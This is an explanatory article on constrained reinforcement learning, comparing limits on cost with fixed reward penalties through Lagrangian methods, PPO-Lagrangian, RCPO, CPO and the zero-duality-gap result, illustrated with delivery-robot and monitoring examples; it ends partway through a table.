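# Constrained reinforcement learning and reward penalties: training cost and reliability in meeting safety and fairness requirements

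## What does it mean to require something of an agent's long-run behaviour?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI system to do a task well while keeping some unwanted event, such as a collision, within a stated limit. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent*, which may be a program that steers a robot or approves loans, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The policy is usually a neural network.

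An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single car journey. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over a long run if the task has no natural end. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Chance affects the surroundings and the agent's choices, so one policy earns different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims for a high *expected* return, the average over all the episodes the policy could produce.

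### A limit beside the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one score, and everything the developer cares about has to go into it. A requirement on long-run behaviour calls for a second score, the *cost*, which counts unwanted events and stays separate from the reward. (The word has nothing to do with the computing expense of training.) The formal problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP: find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d. In symbols, with π for the policy, r for the reward and c for the cost at each step:

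$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

A policy that keeps within the limit is *feasible*. Any other policy is out of the running, whatever its return.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the safety example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. In the CMDP version, the trip money is the reward, each collision adds 1 to the cost, and d is the acceptable number of collisions.

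*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models a bank that repeatedly decides whether to offer an applicant a loan. Repaying a loan improves the applicant's credit record, and defaulting worsens it. A refusal can also worsen it, since the applicant may turn to more expensive credit. The reward is the bank's profit, less an allowance for risk. A separate score records whether applicants receive offers, and its averages in the majority and minority groups must differ by no more than a tolerance ε. This requirement fits the CMDP form as two limits: the majority average minus the minority average is at most ε, and so is the minority average minus the majority average. The long run matters because refusals now affect the credit records of future applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a lender's decisions may steer the population towards states in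 which fairness reduces the reward less.

The simpler approach keeps a single score. A *fixed penalty* subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a *penalty weight* w that the developer chooses before training and never changes:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - w\,J_C(\pi)$$

In the car example, w is the fine, and a fine doesn't forbid anything outright. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) points out that an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. Many constrained methods also use such a weight, called a *multiplier*, but adjust it during training until the agent meets the limit.

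Both formulas contain return and cost, but a person has to supply a different number for each. The limit d specifies an outcome in the units of the cost, such as collisions per trip or a gap in percentage points between groups. The weight w sets how much return is worth giving up to reduce the cost by one unit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for using constraints in deep learning generally, and object that such a weight has no clear meaning by itself and rarely carries over from one problem to another.

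### One limit, three policies

Suppose a delivery robot must use one of three policies throughout. The cost is the number of steps it spends in areas marked as hazardous, and the limit is 25 per episode.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected cost | Feasible at a limit of 25? | Penalty weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | No | Below about 0.22 |
| B | 22 | 24 | Yes | About 0.22 to 0.63 |
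| C | 10 | 5 | Yes | Above about 0.63 |

The limit rules out A, and B has a higher return than C, so the answer is B. With a fixed penalty weight w, the policies score 30 − 60w, 22 − 24w and 10 − 5w. A and B tie at a weight of about 0.22 (8 = 36w), and B and C tie at about 0.63 (12 = 19w). Between those weights, B also scores highest. With a lower weight the robot rushes through the hazards, and with a higher one it gives up more than half of the return it could have earned within the limit.

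A developer who had this table could pick a weight of 0.4, but the table is what training is supposed to discover. The range from 0.22 to 0.63 can't be worked out from the limit of 25 alone, because it depends on the returns and costs of the competing policies. If the developer doubles every reward, the range moves to between 0.44 and 1.26, while a limit of 25 still selects B. This is the practical advantage of stating outcomes. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments in which developers specified behaviour by how often certain events were allowed to occur, and found this preferable to an extensive search over reward functions.

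The approaches also differ when a requirement is impossible to meet. At a limit of 4, none of the three policies is feasible, so the constrained problem has no solution. A fixed penalty still yields one of the three, and a developer who never checks the cost may not notice that the policy breaks the limit. Impossible requirements can arise in realistic problems. Wen and colleagues prove that in some decision problems no policy gives two groups exactly equal average outcomes.

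### Average, episode, probability, step

The CMDP formula limits an average, but many real requirements limit something else. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common formulations. They differ mainly in whether the limit covers a total or each step, and whether it must hold on average, with a given probability or with certainty.

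In an average, good episodes offset bad ones. Policy B's expected cost of 24 could mean 24 hazardous steps in every episode, or 240 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest.

For some purposes, a limit on the average is the wrong requirement. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Saving energy on one trip does not help if the car runs out on another, so the limit has to hold *in each episode*. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference in a small problem. The agent can keep going left, gaining one unit of reward and doing one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. One policy goes left exactly five times. Another goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Both average five units of damage and five of reward, so a limit on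 the average gives no reason to prefer either. Yet under the second policy, about a third of episodes end with more than five units of damage, and about one in six with ten or more.

A requirement may instead cap the *probability* that anything goes wrong, for instance by demanding that the robot enter an unsafe state in at most 1% of episodes. A limit on an average can guarantee this. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.01 is enough. The two requirements are not equivalent, however, because the limit on the average is stricter than necessary. A policy that gets stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps in one episode out of 200 meets the 1% requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to humanoid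 and flying robots, proves a version of the guarantee. Without discounting, a suitably chosen limit on total cost ensures that the limit on probability is met. With discounting, a small violation is possible, and it shrinks as γ approaches 1.

Other requirements, such as a speed limit, apply *at every step*. Wachi and colleagues note that the limit may change along the route. They also show how to turn a limit on a whole episode into a limit on each step, by tracking the remaining budget and requiring that no step use more than that. For the electric car, the remaining budget is the charge left in the battery.

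A single system may face several kinds of requirement at once. Bista describes drones that provide a communications network. The drones must never collide, which is a condition on every moment. They must also keep delays low over a period, which is a statistical condition, and hold a battery reserve for the whole mission.

A requirement may apply only to the finished policy, or also to the agent's behaviour during training. An agent that learns in a simulator can crash without harming anyone, so only its finished policy has to be safe, but an agent that learns on a real road must also be safe while it learns. Learning from recorded data avoids this problem because the agent does not act in the world during training.

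Most constrained methods limit an average. More than half of the roughly 45 representative methods in the survey's table limit an expected total over the episode, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost. This is largely because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so developers can reuse algorithms built for return. Stricter formulations usually achieve more safety but less reward. The largest group in the table uses exactly the CMDP form given above, and only one of that group's methods that learn by live interaction has a theoretical guarantee for the training period. A claim that a method "satisfies the constraint" is therefore clear only if it specifies which constraint and when it holds.

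### Requirement or preference?

The best-known argument for keeping the two scores apart comes from Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019). *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe learning by trial and error. Their argument starts from engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, so safety standards take the form of constraints. A designer who uses a single reward has to translate such a standard into a trade-off, and there is no formula for doing this before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

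Ray and colleagues also argue that once a system meets a safety requirement, lowering the cost further generally doesn't make it meaningfully safer. The limit d marks this saturation point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding every reduction beyond it, as when a high weight pushes the robot from B to C. They conjecture that "don'ts" carry over between tasks better than "dos". A cost for striking a person is relevant whatever a factory robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

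The argument about translation is sound, and the three policies illustrate it. The argument about transfer is, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a conjecture. They also hold that a fixed trade-off ignores safety during training and that constraints solve this problem. That claim is too strong, since Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee, during or after training, for any of the constrained methods that Ray and colleagues went on to test. Critics had also objected that a badly designed cost is no better than a badly designed reward, so constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. The reply was that developers can learn costs from human judgements just as they learn rewards. This is true, but getting the cost right remains as difficult as before.

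Which description fits depends on the saturation argument, which does not hold for everything. Energy use and passenger comfort have no natural threshold. Less jolting is better at every level, and nobody could defend a limit of 25 jolts over one of 20 or 30. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints, but they concede that a penalty may be the more appropriate formulation when a quantity is a soft preference or one objective among several. Their criticism of penalties applies to requirements that are not negotiable.

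Treating a preference for lower cost as a limit is harmful because, once the limit is met, the agent has no reason to reduce cost further. If the robot could also choose a policy D, with a return of 21.9 and a cost of 6, a limit of 25 would still select B, which accepts 18 more hazardous steps per episode for an extra 0.1 of return. Almost any sensible penalty weight would select D over B. B may be acceptable if the cost counts minor scrapes that the operator has budgeted for, but if it counts injuries, it is hard to believe that reducing them below 25 would not improve safety.

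Researchers disagree about whether a second score is needed. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, finds this too narrow for problems with limits on expected totals. The paper's examples, such as a car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort, suggest that most practical problems mix requirements with preferences.

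A developer can use both a limit and a penalty, even for the same quantity. With a limit of 25 and a penalty weight of only 0.01, the limit excludes A, and D scores 21.84 against 21.76 for B. The robot then stays within its limit and also avoids hazards that would gain it almost nothing.

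## How do constrained methods train an agent to stay within a limit?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms update a policy to increase a single score, so they have no direct way to enforce a separate limit. Constrained methods handle the limit in two main ways. *Lagrangian methods* subtract a weighted cost from the reward, as a fixed penalty does, but keep adjusting the weight until the agent meets the limit. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) and related methods keep the limit as a constraint and solve a small constrained problem each time they update the policy.

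### The multiplier as a price

Lagrangian methods take their name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. They fold the return, the cost and the limit into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier λ acts as a price on cost, in units of return. At λ = 1.35, an extra hazardous step is worth taking only if it brings more than 1.35 of extra return. The constrained problem then has the same solution as

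$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda)$$

To see why, suppose an opponent sees the policy and then sets λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracketed term is positive, and the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the term is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

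Training algorithms approximate this contest by taking turns. They improve the policy a little at the current price, measure the cost, and then correct the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - d)\big)$$

The measured cost is usually an average over recent episodes, and the step size η sets how much λ changes in response. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) sets η to 0.035 and starts λ at 1. Suppose the limit is 25 and the first batch of episodes has an average cost of 40. The excess is 15, so λ rises by 0.035 × 15 = 0.525, to 1.525. The agent then learns to lower its cost, and the next batch averages 20. This is 5 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.175 to 1.35. λ is still above its starting value even though the agent is within the limit, because λ accumulates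 all past excesses and shortfalls.

The max(0, ·) in the rule keeps the multiplier λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for causing harm. With this floor, λ stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is at or below the limit. A Lagrangian method therefore lets an agent incur cost up to the limit whenever doing so increases its return.

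The delivery robot from the previous section shows what the developer gains. Suppose that λ starts at 0 with η = 0.01, and that training always finds the best of the three policies at the current price. The robot first uses policy A, whose cost of 60 exceeds the limit by 35. One update raises λ to 0.35, which falls in the range that selects B, although nobody worked out that range beforehand. (The price then sinks by 0.01 per update, because B's cost is 1 below the limit, and after thirteen updates A briefly returns, a small case of the swings that affect these methods.)

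Developers can also use the rule to detect a limit that no policy can meet. With a limit of 4, even the most cautious policy, C, has a cost of 5, so λ grows by η at every update. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for an open-source library of constrained methods, lists an optional upper bound on λ, which stops this growth. If λ keeps growing or stays at its upper bound, the limit may be impossible to meet, or the agent may not yet have learned how to meet it.

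Each limit gets its own multiplier. The bank in the previous section needs two, one for each direction of the gap between groups. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the majority group is 8 points ahead, the multiplier for that direction rises, while the other falls or stays at zero.

A limit that applies in every state needs a separate multiplier, or penalty weight, for each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to output these multipliers. They argue that a single multiplier for all states tends to make an agent too cautious where it is safe and not cautious enough near hazards.

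### From PPO to PPO-Lagrangian

Lagrangian methods most often build on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each available action. The agent acts for a while and records a batch of actions and their results. For each action, PPO estimates the *advantage*, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy earns on average from that situation. A second neural network, the *value estimator* or critic, estimates this average. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It trains on each batch several times, but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, to keep one unlucky batch from badly damaging the policy.

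PPO-Lagrangian adds a second value estimator, which predicts future cost, and the multiplier. In the code of OmniSafe, one round of training runs as follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program averages the cost per episode and updates λ.
3. It estimates two advantages for each recorded action, A_R for return and A_C for cost.
4. It combines them into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
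5. It carries out an ordinary PPO update with the combined advantage and refits both value estimators.

If an action brings 2 more return than usual but also 1.5 more cost, its combined advantage at λ = 1 is 0.5/2, or 0.25, so PPO makes the action more likely. When λ rises to 1.525, as in the example above, the combined advantage falls to about −0.11, and PPO makes the action less likely. The break-even value of λ is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, so at 1.35 the combined advantage is already slightly negative, at about −0.01. As λ rises, the agent first gives up the risky actions that bring the least return per unit of cost.

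Dividing the combined reward and cost objective by 1 + λ leaves the preferred policy unchanged. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a high multiplier λ would otherwise cause large, destabilising changes to the policy. After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. They are equal at λ = 1, and cost has 99% of the weight at λ = 99.

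The combined advantage does not include the limit d. *SoNIC* (2024), a study of robots that move among people, explains that the term λd is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't favour one action over another. The limit affects the policy only through the multiplier. Between multiplier updates, PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a fixed penalty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) likewise describes the general method as running a standard algorithm on the reward minus λ times the cost, while also updating λ. This makes it easy to combine with other algorithms, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists versions for six of them.

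Some methods use a single value estimator to predict the penalised return directly, but Achiam objects that such an estimator may not keep up when λ changes quickly. If the agent can expect a return of 50 and a cost of 30 from some situation, the penalised value is 20 at λ = 1 and 4.25 at λ = 1.525. A single network would have to learn the new value from further experience, and its estimates for every action would be wrong until then. With separate estimators for return and cost, the program already has the 50 and the 30 and only has to redo the subtraction.

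Implementations differ in how separate the estimators are. In Achiam's experiments, both share parameters with the policy. *SoNIC* keeps the cost estimator's parameters independent, which worked better with large batches. *PPO-EAL* (2026), a variant for robot control, has one cost estimator for every cost function.

The update rule can also differ from the textbook formula. OmniSafe, for example, updates λ with an optimizer that the user chooses. Adam, a popular optimizer, divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so its first step would be about 0.035 whether the cost exceeded the limit by 15 or by 150. Two programs with the same η can therefore change λ by very different amounts in response to the same excess.

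### Why the multiplier moves slowly

The update rule works well only if the measured cost reflects how the agent behaves at the current value of λ. After λ rises, the policy needs many small updates to adapt. If λ rises again before the policy has adapted, the new increase is based on behaviour from the old value, and λ may climb far above the level needed to meet the limit.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn this into a formal condition. Their algorithm, RCPO, learns at three speeds:

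- The value estimator learns fastest, so that it can judge the current policy accurately at the current price.
- The policy learns more slowly, so that the estimator has time to catch up with it.
- The multiplier moves slowest, so that the policy has nearly adapted to one price before the next arrives.

At each time step, RCPO subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and uses the result to update the estimator and the policy. It updates λ only after the episode.

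Tessler and colleagues prove that the algorithm settles, with probability 1, on a policy that meets the limit. The proof requires that all step sizes shrink during training and that the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's approach zero, so it is not enough for the multiplier's steps to be smaller. For example, the multiplier's step can be 1/k and the policy's 1/k^0.6 at update k. The ratio is then about 0.16 at the hundredth update and 0.025 at the ten-thousandth.

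The proof assumes that if small changes to a policy can't reduce its cost, the policy is already within the limit. Without this assumption, training could get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit even though a better one exists further away. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the highest return within the limit. Tessler and colleagues note that such a guarantee would require stricter assumptions, which do not hold in practice.

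RCPO can also handle requirements that a value estimator can't learn directly. Estimators rely on quantities that add up step by step with discounting, but a developer may want to limit a robot's average torque, the turning force of its motors. RCPO trains the policy on the discounted sum of torque and uses the true average only to update λ. The proof assumes that any policy whose discounted sum can't be reduced by small changes also satisfies the real limit. This is plausible here because a robot that applies no torque has the lowest possible sum and meets the limit.

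Practical programs follow the theory only loosely. In the settings of Spoor and colleagues, each batch contains 20,000 time steps and training lasts 35 million, so λ changes only 1,750 times. Between changes, the program goes over the batch up to 20 times in portions of 1,024 steps, making roughly 400 small updates to the policy. The multiplier changes slowly because it is updated rarely, even though its step size of 0.035 is more than a hundred times the policy network's learning rate of 0.0003. The two numbers apply to different quantities, however. *PPO-EAL* also updates the multiplier only once per batch, for stability. The convergence proof does not cover runs with constant rates like these, because it requires the ratio of the rates to vanish.

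While the multiplier λ is still adjusting, the agent keeps breaking the limit. Achiam observes that the slow multiplier in the convergence proofs may allow many policies that break the limit during training. Starting λ at a high value would prevent some of these violations, but according to OmniSafe, a large initial λ or a large step size can leave the agent with a low reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that the delay also causes the agent to swing between exceeding the limit and being too cautious.

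A Lagrangian method is better suited to training in a simulator than on a real road, where training requires a method that controls the cost at every update.

### CPO: a small problem at every update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method that aims to keep every policy during training within the limit, or close to it. CPO uses data the agent has already collected with its current policy to predict the return and cost of nearby policies. It therefore doesn't have to test each candidate before adopting it, which would mean letting the agent act with a policy that may be unsafe.

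The prediction assumes that the agent keeps visiting the same situations but chooses actions according to the new policy. Under this assumption, the average cost advantage, A_C, is the extra cost per step from the new choices, and dividing it by 1 − γ gives the extra discounted total. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.02 per step adds 2 to the predicted cost.

A new policy also leads the agent into new situations, which the prediction does not account for. The resulting error is negligible for very small policy changes but grows with larger ones, so CPO limits how far the policy may move. It measures this distance by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the agent visits. A maximum of δ = 0.01 is tight enough that if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, the new one could raise the probability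 of one of them to only about 57%. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, uses the same restriction without a cost limit.

At each update, CPO therefore looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_R\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

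Here π_k is the current policy, and the averages run over situations that π_k visits and actions that π would choose there. Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO simplifies it once more. It treats return and cost as straight-line functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. Writing x for the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

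$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vectors g and b show how fast return and cost change with each parameter, and the matrix H is used to estimate the KL divergence caused by a change in parameters. The policies within the KL divergence limit form an ellipsoid around the current policy. The cost limit excludes part of this ellipsoid, and CPO picks the point in the remaining part with the highest predicted return.

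A network with two parameters can illustrate this. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so that the length of x is at most 1. Raising the first parameter by one unit adds 3 to the return and 5 to the cost, while raising the second by one unit adds 4 to the return and leaves the cost unchanged. The cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | Change in the two parameters | Predicted change in return | Predicted new cost | Price on cost |
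|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.60, +0.80 | +5.0 | 23 | 0 |
| 24 | +0.20, +0.98 | +4.5 | 25 | 0.44 |
| 28 | −0.60, +0.80 | +1.4 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 32 | −1.00, 0 | −3.0 | 27 | None (recovery step) |

At a cost of 20, the best step for return stays within the limit, so CPO takes it. At 24, the same step would raise the cost to 27, so CPO relies more on the harmless second parameter and gives up about 0.5 of return. At 28, the policy is already infeasible, but one step can bring the predicted cost back to 25 while still improving return. At 32, no permitted step reaches the limit, so CPO makes a *recovery step*, which ignores return and cuts the predicted cost as far as the KL restriction allows. This lowers the predicted cost to 27, from which an ordinary step can reach the limit.

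The last column shows that CPO has a multiplier too. The solution moves the parameters in the direction g − νb, adjusted for H, where ν weights the cost as λ does. CPO recalculates ν at every update, so ν goes from 0.44 at a cost of 24 to 1.2 at a cost of 28 without any delay. A Lagrangian method with η = 0.035 that measured a cost of 28 would raise λ by only 0.105. It needs a series of batches above the limit to build up a large λ, and a series below the limit to bring it down again.

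This responsiveness makes each update more complicated. For a policy with 10,000 parameters, H has 100 million entries and is too large to invert at every update, so CPO uses an iterative shortcut, the conjugate gradient method. Because the straight-line predictions are imperfect, CPO then checks the proposed step against the less simplified version of the problem and shortens it until the estimates satisfy both restrictions. This check still relies on data from the old policy, so the true cost of the new policy is unknown until the agent uses it.

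### What CPO's guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can overshoot. If CPO solves its problem exactly, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost that could result if the agent, in any situation, followed the new policy for one action and then returned to the old one.

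With the typical values δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and a modest ε of 0.1, the numerator is about 0.014 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the excess may reach about 140. But if the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this example, because it allows a higher total cost than the agent could reach.

The trouble comes from the squared term. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the total covers roughly 100 steps' worth of cost. The other arises because a new policy can drift, step by step, into situations that the old one never met. Smaller updates help, but holding ε at 0.1, δ would have to shrink about 20,000-fold to bring the possible excess down to 1. (The true requirement is milder, since ε also falls as the two policies become more alike.)

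Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a much stronger guarantee. It applies the limit to an upper bound on the cost, which includes an allowance for the change in policy, so every policy stays within the limit if the first one does. But when γ is close to 1, the allowance is so large that the policy would hardly change, so CPO gives up this guarantee to learn faster.

The practical algorithm departs further from the theorem because it uses simplified functions and a finite sample of episodes. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin in their experiments. A separate model predicts the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and CPO adds this probability to the cost.

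A worst-case bound gives little information about typical behaviour, and in the 2017 tests CPO stayed close to its limits. Later results suggest that the gap between predicted and actual cost does matter. When CPO broke its limits in most of the harder Safety Gym environments, Achiam found that the predicted cost was where it should be and concluded that the prediction was wrong. Whether CPO nearly meets its limits at every update therefore depends on how accurate its local predictions are in a given task, which a developer can't determine in advance from the theorem.

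### Variants and action filters

Several methods keep CPO's aim but simplify the update. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) first calculates the ideal new action probabilities, ignoring what the network can represent, and then trains the network to match them. *CSPO* (2026) gives these ideal probabilities as the old ones multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with A_R − νA_C. This approach avoids the matrix H. In each update, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves the return as if there were no limit, then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the limit. CRPO is simpler still. According to OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, it improves the return while the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it isn't, so it needs no multiplier.

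Another approach corrects the policy's actions before they take effect, without changing the policy itself. Achiam mentions a *safety layer* that does this, along with methods that combine such a layer with projection. Achiam and colleagues describe a similar division in a driving system, where a neural network learns what the car should try to do and a separate planner, which involves no learning, chooses the path and enforces safety. Such a filter acts on individual decisions, so it suits requirements that apply at every step better than a limit on an average. It also needs information about which actions are dangerous. Tessler and colleagues class the safety layer as requiring prior knowledge, unlike RCPO and CPO.

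### Which family do researchers use?

Lagrangian methods are more commonly used in 2025 and 2026. Zhang and colleagues call them the most widely used approach to safe reinforcement learning, and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving, describes them as the most common constrained algorithms. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) finds that they dominate among methods that learn without a model of their surroundings. Spoor and colleagues name PPO as the most widely used base algorithm for Lagrangian methods. These are researchers' descriptions of their own field rather than counts of deployed systems, but they agree with one another.

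The Lagrangian method is popular largely because it is convenient. A developer who already has a working PPO program can add a cost estimator, a combined advantage and one line that updates λ. CPO needs a different kind of optimizer, with a matrix calculation and a step-by-step check at each update, and its theoretical benefit during training is hard to rely on. By 2021 Achiam, CPO's lead author, had turned to improving the Lagrangian update, and described it as "perhaps the most commonly used constrained RL algorithm".

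## Can a penalty in the reward produce the behaviour that a limit asks for?

For the delivery robot, any fixed penalty weight between about 0.22 and 0.63 selected policy B, the best of the three policies within the limit. A developer who plans to search for a weight needs to know whether such a range always exists. A theorem from 2019 does not establish this, although it seems to, because it concerns the best achievable return rather than the policy the developer needs.

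### Zero duality gap

Suppose that a developer fixes a weight w and that training finds the best policy for it. Measured against the limit d, that policy scores

$$D(w) = \max_{\pi}\;\big[\,J_R(\pi) - w\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

This is the fixed-penalty score plus the constant wd, which does not affect the choice of policy. A feasible policy has a cost of at most d, so the second term never lowers its return. D(w) is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit, whatever the weight. The difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best return is the *duality gap*.

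Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero if the reward and cost of each step are bounded, at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*), and the available policies include those that choose actions at random. In the contest from the previous section, the outcome then has the same value whether the opponent sets the penalty weight before or after seeing the policy.

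The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends taking each action in each situation. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares. Mixing two policies' shares in any proportion gives the shares of another policy, so if two combinations of return and cost are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is too. The trade-off curve, which gives the highest return at each level of cost, is therefore concave. At any point on it, a straight line can touch the curve from above, and the slope of that line is the weight at which D(w) equals the best return. Limits and weights therefore give the same trade-off curve.

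### A tie at the right weight

Lowering policy B's return from 22 to 16, with everything else unchanged, shows what the theorem leaves open. A still has a return of 30 and a cost of 60, C has a return of 10 and a cost of 5, and the limit is 25.

| Penalty weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 | A |
| 0.35 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 8.3 | A |
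| 0.364 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | A and C tie |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | C |

No penalty weight makes B the best option, because B beats C only at weights below about 0.32 and beats A only at weights above about 0.39. At low weights the robot chooses A and breaks the limit, and at high weights it chooses C and is as cautious as possible.

B is not the best answer either, if the robot may choose a policy at random before each episode. With a 4/11 chance of A (about 36%) and a 7/11 chance of C, the expected cost is exactly 25 and the expected return is 17.3, against 16 for B. The theorem gets this value right. A and C tie at a weight of 4/11, or 0.364, where D(w) is also 17.3. (The weight equals the share of A only because of the numbers in this example.)

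At that weight, however, A alone, C alone and every random mix of the two have the same score. Training on the penalised reward alone therefore doesn't favour the 36% mix over A, which exceeds the limit by 35. If the weight is slightly higher or lower, either A alone or C alone has the highest score.

This matters more when the tied policies are far apart. In the original example, where B returns 22, the best mix is 35 parts B to one part A and returns 22.2, so a developer whose weight selects B loses only 1%. If many policies lie close together on a smoothly bending trade-off curve, some weight will usually select one near the limit. The problem is serious where the curve has a long straight stretch, because a small change in the weight moves the agent from one end to the other.

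### The monitoring problem

The four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem later showed that knowing the right penalty weight can do little to identify the behaviour that meets the limits (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). In their example, an agent must monitor two regions, R1 and R2, with a third place, R0, between them. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0.

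One solution is to toss a fair coin at every step to decide between the two available moves. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The requirements for the two regions take up two thirds of the time, so no policy that meets them can spend more than a third at R0.

If weights replace the requirements, each weight is a bonus, because the requirements set a minimum. The agent earns 1 for a step at R0, w₁ for a step in R1 and w₂ for a step in R2. If the two weights differ, the agent neglects the region with the lower weight. The table assumes that w₁ is higher when they differ; if w₂ is higher, R1 and R2 swap roles.

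| Weights | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, w₁ higher | Alternates between R0 and R1 | Never watches R2 |
| Both below 1 and equal | Spends every second step at R0 | Half the time is left for regions that need two thirds |
| w₁ above 1 and higher than w₂ | Stays in R1 permanently | Never watches R2 |
| Both above 1 and equal | Stays in whichever region it enters first | Neglects the other region and R0 |
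| Both exactly 1 | Anything at all | Every policy earns 1 per step |

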